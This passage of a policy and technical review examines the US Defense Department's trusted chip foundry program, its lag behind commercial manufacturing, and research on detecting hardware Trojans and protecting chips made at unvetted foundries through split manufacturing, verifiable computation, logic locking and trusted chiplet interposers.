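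Many military chips do not need the most advanced manufacturing processes. Coleman's panel noted that no single process or factory could meet all the Department's needs, which include old silicon technologies and the compound materials used in radars and radios. A gallium nitride power amplifier would gain nothing from a 3-nanometre silicon process. The shortage matters most for chips that process large amounts of data within tight limits on size and power, such as the one in the GPS receiver.

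### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

For a decade, the Department's answer to these economics was its contract with IBM, which tied the military to that company's business decisions.

Mak criticised the Department for failing to prepare for the risk of relying on one company. Its strategy dealt with integrity and confidentiality but not with that risk.

In July 2014 the Department of Defense reported to Congress that TAPO had renewed its multi-year contract for advanced chips. Three months later, IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries. Coleman's panel said IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the factories, and called the payment a sign of the industry's "unforgiving economics".

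GAO considered other accredited suppliers, other American-owned foundries with leading-edge technology, and foundries abroad, but found that none could replace IBM in the near term. In the longer term, the Department could try to develop better ways of checking chips, new manufacturing methods or a factory of its own, but each carried its own risks. The details remain restricted.

That left GlobalFoundries, which was formed in 2009 from the manufacturing arm of the American chip designer AMD. The transfer from IBM closed in July 2015, with the proxy board in charge of the secure business. According to Blessing, GlobalFoundries US inherited IBM's contract and could renew it each year until 2023.

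The arrangement secured the factories but did not ensure that they would keep developing newer technology. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries announced that it would keep selling its existing processes but would not develop any more advanced than 12 nanometres. Blessing writes that the decision surprised the Department and meant that TAPO's contracts could no longer guarantee access to the most advanced chips.

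The military had no way to make accredited foundries develop newer manufacturing processes. A take-or-pay contract reserves capacity on the processes a foundry already offers, but it does not pay for the next generation. Developing that generation costs billions of dollars and depends on orders from companies that make phones, graphics cards and servers.

DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process on 31 March 2023, more than four and a half years after the company decided not to develop any generation beyond it. The process was an improvement for military programs, but it was no longer close to the leading edge. Coleman's panel found that the Department had no plan to accredit anything more advanced.

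In September 2023 the Department awarded GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract worth $3.1 billion. Blessing reports that it covers chips at 12 nanometres and larger, along with design tools and libraries of ready-made circuitry. The contract averages $310 million a year, while Mak wrote in 2015 that running a leading-edge factory costs up to several billion dollars a year. The Department is therefore paying for secure access to a commercial factory rather than for the development of a new process.

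### How far accredited chips fell behind

When the program began, its foundry was at the leading edge. By 2023 the gap was several generations wide.

| Date | Most advanced process at a trusted foundry | Most advanced process in commercial volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2005 | 90 nm | 90 nm |
| July 2015 | Larger than 14 nm | 14 nm |
| August 2018 | Larger than 14 nm | 7 nm |
| March 2023 | 12 nm | 3 nm |

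The entries for 2015 and 2018 follow from Coleman's account that GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process was accredited in March 2023. Intel and Samsung were making commercial 14-nanometre chips in volume by mid-2015. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips by mid-2018 and 3-nanometre chips by the start of 2023.

Node labels are only a rough guide. They no longer correspond to the size of any particular feature on the chip, and one company's 7-nanometre process may resemble another's 10-nanometre process. But the gap in 2023 is too large for naming differences to explain, because TSMC had introduced 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre generations since its own 12-nanometre-class process.

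Government documents can also make the gap look smaller than it was. In 2015 the commercial leaders had reached 14 nanometres, but GAO generally counted any process of 90 nanometres or smaller as leading-edge, including some that were a decade old.

Money may not be the only obstacle to catching up. Coleman's panel argued that the older model of trust, which relies on controlling people, is incompatible with the most advanced factories. These factories are highly automated and already collect detailed data on every wafer. The panel thought adding controls on their staff would be expensive and achieve little.

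The program's controls can evidently work in an automated factory, so "incompatible" may be too strong. IBM ran its trusted work in an automated plant, so it needed fewer cleared staff. DMEA also accredited GlobalFoundries' factory in Malta, which uses large wafers and automated handling. It is less clear that a company making 3-nanometre chips would accept the cost and disruption for so little business.

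DMEA's rules on ownership and location exclude TSMC, the industry's leader, because it is Taiwanese and makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. The Defense Department has turned to new factories in the United States, including Intel's, for its most advanced chips.

### Accredited factories with new owners

Older accredited factories have also been changing owners. In 2019 GlobalFoundries agreed to sell its East Fishkill plant, once IBM's most advanced, to onsemi, and kept its newer factory at Malta. East Fishkill was accredited under onsemi in October 2024, five and a half years after the companies agreed to the sale.

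The accreditation lets the military use the plant for trusted work again. The plant once supplied the government's most advanced chips, but onsemi mainly makes chips that control power and sense light, which matter to electric cars and factories as well as weapons. The accreditation therefore does not help programs that need an advanced processor.

SkyWater, which runs the accredited factory in Minnesota, changed hands in 2026. IonQ, a quantum computing company based in Maryland, announced on 26 January that it would buy the company. SkyWater's accreditation was part of the attraction. In its announcement, IonQ stressed the value of access to a "Trusted U.S. foundry" and said the purchase would help it support Defense Department programs (quoted in Ferguson, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*).

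The two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, disagreed about IonQ's deal to buy SkyWater. SkyWater makes specialised chips for several quantum computing companies, and Ferguson, the commission's chairman, feared that IonQ would delay its rivals' orders or learn their technical secrets, so he wanted it to accept conditions. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry* that the other commissioner, Mark Meador, did not believe that the merger would lessen competition. The disagreement left the commission without a majority for any conditions, and it cleared the $1.8 billion purchase.

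The Pentagon had privately supported Ferguson. Semafor's *Pentagon loses pressure campaign to restrict quantum merger* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, urged Ferguson to guarantee rival companies access to SkyWater's chips. Michael had approved the Department's 2025 instruction on trusted chips. The proposed settlement would also have required IonQ to wall off competitors' technical information and accept an outside monitor.

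Michael was concerned about the government's investments in quantum computing, not the security of military chips. But a defence contractor that competes with IonQ could face the same problem as a rival quantum company. Accreditation limits who may see a classified design. It does not give customers a fixed place in the production queue, and was not meant to stop a foundry's owner from favouring its own products. Moving a design to another foundry is slow and expensive, and Ferguson thought a sudden switch could delay a quantum company by many months.

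IonQ completed its purchase of SkyWater on 31 July 2026. In the announcement, SkyWater said it would operate as a subsidiary under its own name and chief executive, and still described itself as a Category 1A accredited foundry. It did not say there whether DMEA would re-accredit the Minnesota factory, as DMEA had when SkyWater took over in 2017.

DMEA accredits individual sites, so a company with one accredited factory may have others that are not. SkyWater's *Strengthening America's Semiconductor Foundation* describes how the company bought a large factory in Austin, Texas, from the German chipmaker Infineon in June 2025. The Austin factory did not inherit the accreditation of SkyWater's Minnesota factory. A program that orders from SkyWater therefore has to check which factory will make its wafers and whether that factory is on DMEA's list.

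## Does accreditation show that a chip has not been tampered with?

Accreditation shows that DMEA has vetted a site's people and procedures, but not that anyone has checked its chips for tampering. Supporters of the program argue that the vetting is still good evidence that the chips are sound.

### The case for vetting suppliers first

Glum, who wrote as a board member of the Potomac Institute, a policy research body, gives two reasons to rely on accredited suppliers. First, a program that buys from a vetted supplier can start production at once, whereas reviewing every finished part could delay it by years. Second, he writes, "no known malicious parts" have come from accredited suppliers in more than 15 years.

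The argument for vetting first is strong. A saboteur at an accredited site has to obtain a clearance or get past colleagues who hold one. Custody records show who handled each batch, which makes an insider easier to trace and may deter some from trying.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, who specialise in inspecting chips, also advise designers of highly sensitive chips to start with measures of this kind: authenticated design files, strict access controls and traceable change logs. These reduce the opportunities for tampering before anyone has to inspect a chip under a microscope.

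### Fifteen years without a known malicious part

Glum's second reason is harder to assess because he does not say how many parts were inspected, how an inspector would have found a Trojan, or whether unaccredited suppliers have a worse record.

The number of designs examined matters because a clean record means little if few were checked. If inspectors thoroughly examine 300 chip designs and find no Trojans, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such designs carry one. After 30 clean designs, they can say with the same confidence only that the share is below about 10 percent. Without the number examined, nobody can do this calculation for accredited suppliers.

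The method of inspection matters even more. The Defense Department began vetting chip makers partly because its advisers believed that tests could not reliably find a malicious change. If they were right, the record would show no tampering whether or not someone had infiltrated a supplier. A Defense Science Board task force (2017) added that a well-made malicious insertion cannot be detected until an attacker activates it, and may then look like a design flaw. Engineers investigating a failed radar, for example, might fix the apparent flaw without suspecting sabotage.

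How much the clean record should reassure an analyst depends on how likely investigators were to find a Trojan if one existed. Suppose the analyst initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that at least one accredited chip design contains a Trojan. The clean record should lower that estimate to about 1 percent if investigators would by now have had a 90 percent chance of finding the Trojan, but only to about 9.5 percent if they would have had a 5 percent chance.

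The chance that tampering would be discovered is unknown. According to the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019), third-party chip buyers rarely have the equipment to detect malicious circuits or the training to use it. Checks for suspected counterfeits start with the packaging and paperwork, then move to the chip's dimensions and surface markings. These checks may expose a fake, but they would miss an altered circuit inside a genuine package.

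The Department does have specialist laboratories, in a network called the Joint Federated Assurance Center. In 2023 Coleman's panel found that the network lacked resources and that its laboratories were not widely known.

As for unaccredited suppliers, the 2017 task force saw incidents that may have been failed attempts to insert malicious parts into critical weapons, but it could not tell whether such attempts were common. Its confirmed examples of malicious insertion all came from the commercial sector: Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, code hidden in Juniper's network routers, and a software update from the chip company FTDI that disabled computers containing copies of its chips. None of these cases involved a foundry secretly altering a customer's chip.

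Glum does not cite a Trojan from an unaccredited foundry either. If neither group has a known case, the clean record cannot show that accreditation prevented Trojans. The record does make frequent, crude sabotage unlikely, because a string of unexplained failures over 15 years would probably have prompted an investigation. Glum also uses the record to argue for expanding the program to require accreditation for new American factories built with federal subsidies.

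### Trusting people and trusting data

Coleman's panel raised the more basic objection that the program mainly protects confidentiality and "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice will ensure integrity. For assurance that the chip matches its design, the Department relies on the quality control the foundry would do for any customer.

The panel described the program as "based on trusting humans". In its view, it is reasonable to assume that cleared staff have not sabotaged production, but this cannot be proved. The panel contrasted the program with the Department's quantifiable assurance effort, an approach "based on trusting data" that was still a prototype in 2023. Under that approach, analysts look for signs of tampering in design and manufacturing records. For example, an unexplained delay might mean that someone had time to interfere with a batch of wafers, and a surplus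 of finished chips might mean that someone was making unauthorised copies.

The objection is fair, but it leaves out the custody records and process controls that DMEA audits. The panel praised the independent assessors who work alongside suppliers and wanted similar assessors for the newer approach. But confirming that staff followed a procedure does not involve examining the chip.

The panel also described the program's scope inconsistently, in one place as fabrication only and in another as including design and packaging. Its criticism therefore fits the foundry contract better than the wider accreditation scheme.

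Relying on data still requires trusting people. The foundry collects the manufacturing records, so a dishonest foundry could falsify them or leave something out. The panel recommended using both clearances to protect secrets and data checks to protect integrity.

### Where tampering is most likely

The panel rated the risk at each stage of a custom chip's life, given the protections available in 2023. It defined risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. It considered the harm from a loss of integrity high at every stage, so the integrity ratings differ only because of differences in likelihood.

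| Stage | Risk to integrity | Risk to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the program |
| Verification of the design | Medium to high | Depends on the program |
| Mask fabrication | Medium to low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing after manufacture | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration | High | Depends on the program |

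"Depends on the program" means that the likelihood depends mainly on decisions by the military program buying the chip. For example, a program that lets a contractor design a secret chip on an ordinary office network creates a risk that has little to do with chip design itself.

According to these ratings, the secure foundry protects one of the stages that need protection least. The panel complained that the Department had concentrated on masks and wafers and made only minimal efforts at the most vulnerable stages, and it advised against giving priority to further spending on mask and wafer security.

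Packaging and testing are also the stages American companies are least likely to do at home. Defense Department officials say that 98 percent of the assembly, packaging and testing of all microelectronics happens overseas, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China, according to Naval Technology's *Risky companies fall through the cracks as US speed up defence procurement*. That figure is for the whole market, so the share for sensitive custom chips may be much lower. The federal purchasing database is little help here, because it lists nearly all microcircuits as originating in the United States.

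### Could someone sabotage a leading-edge factory unnoticed?

The panel thought it would be extremely difficult to alter a chip or its manufacturing process in a leading-edge factory without detection. Small deviations can ruin wafers, so these factories measure each step closely. A saboteur who changed a step would probably disturb measurements that engineers already watch. Setting wafers aside to tamper with them would cause a delay. Foundries also guard their customers' designs carefully, and the panel concluded that attackers would find almost any other target easier.

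This reasoning works best against a lone saboteur on the factory floor. Dorschel and colleagues consider a different attacker, who changes the design file on its way to the foundry or after it arrives. The factory's measurements then look normal because every machine is following the altered file. They argue that one person with access to the files could do this alone, without any unusual step in production.

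Accreditation has some value against tampering because an accredited foundry and mask maker control who can open a design file and record changes to it. Dorschel and colleagues recommend these precautions. The panel's advice to spend less on mask and wafer security could be risky if programs took it to mean spending less on these controls.

A hostile foundry would be more dangerous than a single hostile employee, because its managers, or a government with power over them, would control both the production line and the measurements that are supposed to reveal tampering. Someone worried about Chinese pressure on Taiwan might therefore reject the panel's low rating for a Taiwanese factory, however automated it was.

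The panel's membership may also have influenced its conclusions. It included employees of Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft, all of which could benefit if the military relied more on commercial production. But it also included the NSA's head of hardware reverse engineering and an expert from Sandia. The members heard classified briefings and published their ratings with little explanation, so outsiders cannot check how the panel reached its ratings. The panel's view is also not fully independent of the 2017 task force's, because John Manferdelli co-chaired the task force and sat on the panel.

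The review covered only digital custom chips made with the newest types of transistor. Most accredited foundries use older processes, some with little automation, where a change might be easier to hide. The panel's low rating for wafer fabrication may not apply to them.

### Comparing finished chips with their designs

Inspection is a more direct way to look for tampering. An inspector photographs the circuit inside a finished chip and compares the images with the design file. Microscopes and image-processing software have improved since the Defense Science Board's 2005 warning.

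In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the method on four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The chips contained about 3.4 million standard cells in total, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine to build digital chips. Each standard cell performs one simple operation. Designers also put filler cells, which do no computing, in the gaps.

The researchers split into two teams. Because the chips had already been made, the first team made ten changes to the design files for each chip instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The second team, which didn't know where the changes were, looked for places where the chip and the file disagreed. Its task was the same as if the chip had been altered. Four of the ten changes simulated adding a working cell where the file showed filler, and the other six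 simulated replacing one working cell with another.

To see the cells, the second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip. It then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope, which uses electrons to show details too small to see with light. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the design file and cut out an image of every cell.

The software then looked for vias, the tiny vertical connections found in working cells, in the places marked as filler. It also compared each working cell with a reference image of the same type of cell and flagged any that looked different.

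The team found 37 of the 40 changes. It caught all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced cells. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also flagged 517 cells that nobody had changed, about 0.015 percent of the total. Some of these false alarms came from dirt on the chips. Ruhr University Bochum notes that one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres.

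A person has to look at each flagged cell, but a few hundred images are manageable. Photographing the chip takes longer. Puschner and colleagues needed between 23 and 53 hours to photograph an area of about one to two square millimetres on each chip. At their speed on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need more than five months of continuous work to photograph 100 square millimetres. A microscope built for imaging chips would presumably be faster.

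### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same images to find out whether they were too poor to show the three missed changes or the cells were too similar.

They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias. To reduce the effect of dirt and blur, they combined up to 50 images of each type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then compared pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, and calculated the share of vias that matched. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

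Their method found every replaced cell in the original test, including the three that the 2023 team had missed.

| Process | Replaced cells found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Replaced cells found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
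| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method had a high false-alarm rate at 65 nanometres because it misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. The 2023 method performed much better on those images, so the researchers suggest using both methods together.

The 2023 team found all 24 replaced cells, but it had chosen the changes at random. An attacker could choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs with identical via patterns at 28 nanometres, one at 40 and one at 90. They found none at 65 nanometres, though the closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the lookalike pairs have opposite functions, so swapping one cell for the other reverses part of the chip's logic. A sharper image of the same layer would help little if the two patterns are identical.

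To see how much harm this could do, the researchers altered the design of a small open-source processor. Changing two or three cells was enough to remove the barrier between ordinary programs and protected data. They tested the change only in design files, not in manufactured chips. Ordinary use might expose this change, because programs would gain access they should not have. A Trojan that stayed dormant until a rare event would be harder to notice but would need more cells.

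Designers can remove most of this weakness by leaving out the lookalike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues barred nine types of cell from their 28-nanometre design, the chip's area grew by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

### The limits of inspection

Both studies assume that the design file has not been tampered with. If a disloyal designer adds a Trojan before the file is finished, the chip will still match the file. Comparing the two can reveal changes made to masks or wafers, which Coleman's panel considered the least likely, but not changes made during design, where the panel rated the risk as high.

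The pictures also show only the lowest layer of the chip, so a change confined to the wiring above would not appear in them. Some changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon would not appear either, because they can alter how a transistor behaves without changing its shape. More specialised microscope techniques can reveal some of these changes, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive.

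Inspection of this kind also destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample and must assume that the rest are the same. That assumption is reasonable for a change in the masks, which affects every chip made with them, but much less so for packaging or delivery, where someone could replace a few individual chips. If an attacker swaps five chips in an order of 500, a buyer who destroys ten at random has only about a 10 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. A buyer who destroys 100 would still miss all five about a third of the time.

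Some methods leave the chip intact, but they are not yet practical replacements. X-ray imaging can show very fine detail, but so far it has required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Infrared light passes through silicon and needs much simpler equipment, but it shows less detail.

It is also uncertain how well electron microscopes would work on newer chips. The most advanced chip in either study was made at 28 nanometres, while accredited foundries now go down to 12 and commercial ones much further. Pairs of cells had an average similarity score of 0.5 at 28 nanometres and about 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older processes. Dorschel and colleagues expect smaller cells to be even more alike, but they studied only one set of 28-nanometre cells, and another manufacturer's might be easier to tell apart.

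## Can a chip from an unaccredited foundry be protected or checked by design?

Engineers have proposed several ways to use an advanced foundry that the military has not vetted. Most combine its work with parts from an older accredited factory. Merritt reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (2017) that the Defense Department hoped such techniques would let it order even classified chips from any foundry, and that it hoped to be able to use several leading-edge factories by 2019.

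### Splitting the layers between two foundries

A chip has its transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and an accredited factory adds the rest. Staff at the advanced foundry see the logic gates but not all the connections between them.

Split manufacturing mainly protects confidentiality. It also partly protects integrity, because a saboteur who doesn't know what a gate does will struggle to find a useful place for a Trojan. The foundry cannot sell extra copies, since the chips do not work without their upper wiring. But the military still needs the advanced foundry to deliver wafers, so availability does not improve.

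According to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford suggested split manufacturing to DARPA around 2006. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a program called Trusted Integrated Chips to develop it. *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011) set out a four-year plan to start at 130 nanometres, move to 65 and finish at 32, 28 or 22, with Sandia coordinating the manufacturing.

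It is unclear whether the program reached the smaller nodes it targeted, and IARPA's public summary gives no results. The clearest published result is at 130 nanometres, the program's starting point. A paper abstract on SemiWiki describes working test chips whose manufacture was split after the first metal layer, with almost no loss of speed or increase in area. Perez and Pagliarini cite demonstrations with almost no faulty chips and a performance loss of about 5 percent.

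The two factories have to meet at a layer that both can handle. A wire at the top of the advanced foundry's part must be wide enough for the accredited factory to land a via on it:

wire width ≥ via width + 2 × safety margin

If the accredited factory makes vias 200 nanometres wide and needs a margin of 50 nanometres on each side, the wire each via connects to must be at least 300 nanometres wide. The lowest wires on an advanced chip are much finer than that, so an old factory has to take over at a higher metal layer, where fewer connections remain to hide. In one large test circuit, a split at the eighth metal layer left 1.2 percent as many open connections as a split at the second.

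### How much of the hidden wiring an attacker can infer

Layout software places connected gates close together to save space and reduce signal delay, so an attacker can guess the missing connections by joining each loose end to the nearest plausible partner. The attacker can easily rule out some partners, for example those that would connect two outputs or make the signal arrive too late. Perez and Pagliarini compared published attacks of this kind.

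| Attack | Gates in the circuit | Hidden connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest partner (2013) | 6 | 100% |
| Nearest partner (2013) | 3,513 | 94% |
| Network flow, with more clues (2018) | 3,513 | 93% |
| Network flow, with more clues (2018) | 94,249 | 17% |
| Nearest partner, large circuit (2016) | 847,000 | 5.5% |
| Machine learning (2018) | 847,000 | 2.6% |

The attacks do much worse on large circuits, and a modern chip is larger than any of these circuits. But an attack with a low recovery rate can still narrow the options. One method from 2016 found the exact partner less than 1 percent of the time, yet its shortlist contained the right one in 82 percent of cases. A saboteur may also need to understand only a small part of the chip.

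Two attacks from 2019 instead searched for any wiring that would make the circuit behave correctly. They reproduced the full function of both the 3,513-gate and 94,249-gate circuits. However, *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) points out that for this type of attack, the attacker must already have a working chip to compare with. A foundry making the first batch would not have one, though it might later obtain one from a captured weapon.

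Designers can respond by moving gates apart or lifting more wires into the hidden layers. According to *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017), the network-flow attack defeated most earlier defences of this kind.

The commercial obstacles may be harder to overcome. In NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a working group of government and industry engineers saw no near-term prospect of using split manufacturing with an untrusted foundry. Each pair of factories is in effect a new manufacturing process, and the companies have to align their masks, use compatible materials and share closely guarded technical data. Customers also need ready-made circuits tested on the new process, and the group cited an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing such circuits for TSMC alone. In 2020 Perez and Pagliarini wrote that split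 manufacturing was still not part of the chip supply chain.

### Having a slow trusted chip check a fast one

In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues proposed letting the advanced foundry make a whole chip and then checking everything the chip computes. The fast chip, the prover, returns each answer with a mathematical proof. A slower chip from a trusted foundry, the verifier, checks the proof. The scheme protects the integrity of the results even if the prover contains a Trojan that no inspection would find.

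The computation has to consist of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers so that each layer uses only results from the one before. All the numbers are remainders after division by a large prime. The two chips then go through these steps:

1. The verifier passes the input to the prover. The prover computes every layer, keeps the intermediate results and returns an answer.
2. The verifier encodes the answer as a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point. The resulting number serves as a fingerprint of the whole answer.
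3. If the answer is right, the fingerprint equals a very long sum that involves the values in the previous layer. Computing that sum would take the verifier too long, so the chips use a procedure called sum-check. It replaces the question of whether the sum is right with a question about two values of the previous layer's polynomial.
4. The prover sends a short polynomial that links those two values. The verifier picks a random point on it, which gives a single fingerprint for the previous layer.
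5. The chips repeat steps 3 and 4 until they reach the input. The verifier knows the input, so it calculates that fingerprint itself and accepts the answer only if the two match.

A small example with ordinary numbers shows how sum-check works. Suppose the prover has to show that the values of 2st + s + 3 add up to 16 when s and t are each 0 or 1. The prover adds the expressions for t = 0 and t = 1 and sends the result, 4s + 6. The verifier evaluates this formula at s = 0 and s = 1, gets 6 and 10, and checks that they add up to 16. It then picks a random s, say 5, for which the formula gives 26.

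With s fixed at 5, the prover sends 10t + 8. The verifier checks that 8 and 18 add up to 26, then picks a random t, say 7, which gives 78. Finally, it puts s = 5 and t = 7 into the original expression and gets 70 + 5 + 3, which is also 78.

If the prover had given the sum as 17, it would have needed a different first formula, such as 5s + 6. That formula agrees with the true one only at s = 0. For any other s, the error carries over into the next round, and the final comparison will almost certainly expose it. The real system picks from about two quintillion numbers instead of a handful, so it is very unlikely to pick one where the two formulas agree.

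Wahby and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a wrong answer is below (log₂ |y| + 5d log₂ G) / p, where |y| is the number of output values, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in each layer and p the prime. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 outputs and a prime near 2^61, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. This limit holds no matter how much computing power the prover has.

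### When checking costs less than computing

The scheme is worthwhile only if the prover and verifier together cost less than a trusted chip that does the whole computation itself:

cost of prover + cost of verifier < cost of the trusted chip alone

Producing a proof takes far more work than producing an answer, so the prover needs a large technological advantage. Wahby and colleagues assume that the energy per operation falls with the cube of the feature size and the area with the square. Going from 350 to 7 nanometres would then cut energy by a factor of 125,000 and area by a factor of 2,500.

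The verifier must also do less work than a trusted chip running the whole computation alone. For the computation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations, the researchers' cost formula gives about 100,000 multiplications for the verifier. The trusted chip would need about 164,000 if half the operations are multiplications. Nearly all the verifier's work is handling the input and output, so it saves more on computations with many layers.

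One example the researchers give is the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that engineers use in signal processing and some cryptography. They assumed a 350-nanometre trusted foundry and a 7-nanometre untrusted one. The energy figures below include communication and storage.

| Points in the transform | Verifier energy (microjoules) | Prover energy (microjoules) | Compared with the trusted chip alone |
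|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 380 | 0.7 | Worse |
| 1,024 | 2,700 | 16 | About equal |
| 8,192 | 17,000 | 220 | Better |

For transforms larger than 1,024 points, Wahby and colleagues report that the pair has a two- to threefold advantage over the trusted chip alone. If that applies to energy at 8,192 points, the trusted chip alone would use roughly 35,000 to 50,000 microjoules, compared with about 17,000 for the pair. The researchers simulated the smallest design and used a cost model for the larger ones, but did not manufacture the chips.

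These figures exclude the preparation of random challenges and data about the circuit's wiring, which the verifier needs before each run. Preparing them takes more work than the computation itself. The researchers assumed that thousands of verifiers would share this data. Each site would receive it on encrypted hard drives, and a busy system could use up a 10-terabyte drive in a day.

A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers called this assumption "preposterous" in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017). They designed a system that runs many copies of one computation on different data, so one preparation serves them all. With the preparation included, the system breaks even on energy at about 30 copies. It can also handle computations 500 times larger than the 2016 system. It compares less well on manufacturing cost, and the team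 again relied on simulation.

Later designers have built on this work to produce proofs faster. *zkPHIRE*, for instance, describes a 2025 accelerator for zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a result without revealing the private data behind it. A faster prover would do little to reduce the 2016 scheme's energy use, however, because the verifier uses about 99 percent of the energy.

The Defense Department would gain little from the scheme for most chips. Wahby and colleagues found that the untrusted foundry must be more than a decade ahead of the trusted one for the scheme to be worthwhile, but by 2023 the most advanced accredited foundry was less than a decade behind. The scheme is also poorly suited to programs that make many comparisons or manipulate individual bits, because they require enormous circuits when converted to additions and multiplications.

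Even where the scheme works, it neither hides the prover's design from the foundry nor guarantees availability. If a Trojan makes the prover stop or give wrong answers, the verifier can raise an alarm or shut the system down, but it cannot supply the right answer in time, so a radar that relied on the prover would still stop working.

### Leaving the secret out until after manufacture

A designer can also withhold the sensitive function from the foundry altogether. With an FPGA, for example, the buyer loads the circuit after manufacture. This protects confidentiality, and FPGAs are widely produced, but an FPGA draws more power than a custom chip that does the same job.

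The buyer then has to protect the data that configures the chip. If the chip decrypts that data with a key built into its circuitry, foundry staff may be able to read the key from the design. A physically unclonable function avoids this problem. This circuit turns tiny, accidental differences between chips into a number unique to each chip, and the chip can derive its key from that number. The key is not in the design file, so stealing the file does not reveal it.

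According to NDIA, Xilinx and Intel had already put such circuits into mass-produced FPGAs by 2017. Engineers must ensure that heat, voltage changes and ageing do not alter the number the circuit produces, because a chip that derives the wrong key cannot read its own configuration.

Custom chips can use a related method called logic locking. The designer adds gates that scramble the circuit's signals unless the chip holds a secret key. For example, one added gate might reverse a signal whenever its key bit is wrong. The owner loads the key after manufacture, so the foundry sees the added gates but isn't given the key.

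Locking has a poor record against attackers who have a working chip. They can look for an input on which two possible keys give different outputs, try it on the chip, discard the keys that give the wrong output, and repeat. *Hardware Security*, a page by an NYU research group, states that attacks have defeated every proposed locking and camouflage scheme. The group developed some of those attacks, so it has an interest in stressing their power.

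A custom chip can instead contain a small FPGA block for its most sensitive part, so that the rest keeps the speed of custom circuitry. The block takes up extra space, but *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) cites a design tool that reduces this extra space by a factor of 3.3.

Withholding a chip's function from the foundry does less to protect the chip's integrity. A foundry that doesn't know what a chip will do can still add a circuit that leaks keys or shuts the chip down on a signal. The approach also moves much of the risk to whoever loads the key or configuration, and Coleman's panel rated the danger of tampering at that stage as high. An accredited site could load the key or configuration without owning a chip factory.

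### Trusted assembly of chiplets

Many advanced processors now consist of several small chips, or chiplets, in one package. The chiplets often sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. A designer can put the confidential functions on a chiplet from an accredited foundry and buy the others from a more advanced foundry. An accredited factory can also make the interposer, so that the other foundry doesn't see how the chiplets connect.

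Building a system from chiplets is similar to split manufacturing but easier, because joining finished chips takes much less precision than adding fine wiring to a half-made one. It adds development cost, and the connections between chiplets are slower and more exposed than wires inside a single chip.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that connects chiplets and also controls their access to memory. A trusted domestic factory could make it at 65 or 90 nanometres. All traffic between the chiplets passes through circuits in the interposer, which check whether the sender is allowed to read or write the memory it requests. The interposer assigns each message its sender's identity, so one chiplet cannot pose as another.

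The checks also cover the messages that processors use to keep their copies of shared data consistent. Without these checks, a Trojan could request sole control of a piece of memory that belongs to another chiplet, collect the replies and overwrite the data. Neither the other chiplet nor the operating system would detect a problem.

In tests on a design with 64 processor cores, these message checks slowed programs by about 4 percent on average. Williams and colleagues also report that the secured design used 3.2 percent less power than an unsecured one. Some of that saving came from power regulators built into the secured design's interposer, which the unsecured design's simpler interposer lacked, rather than from the security features. The team is reviewing its own earlier research, not a product in military use.

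The interposer controls where data can go but does not check whether a chiplet has computed it correctly. A malicious processor could still corrupt any data it has permission to change, and could get some information about its neighbours from delays in shared traffic. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) notes that most earlier work on physical leaks of this kind in chiplet packages only analysed the threat or proposed defences.

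Chips that run AI models could be especially exposed to malicious chiplets, according to Knechtel and colleagues. These chips move large amounts of data between processors and memory in predictable patterns, which a malicious chiplet might use to work out a model's structure or steal its weights, the numbers set during training. The researchers know of no work on this risk in packages with chiplets from several suppliers.

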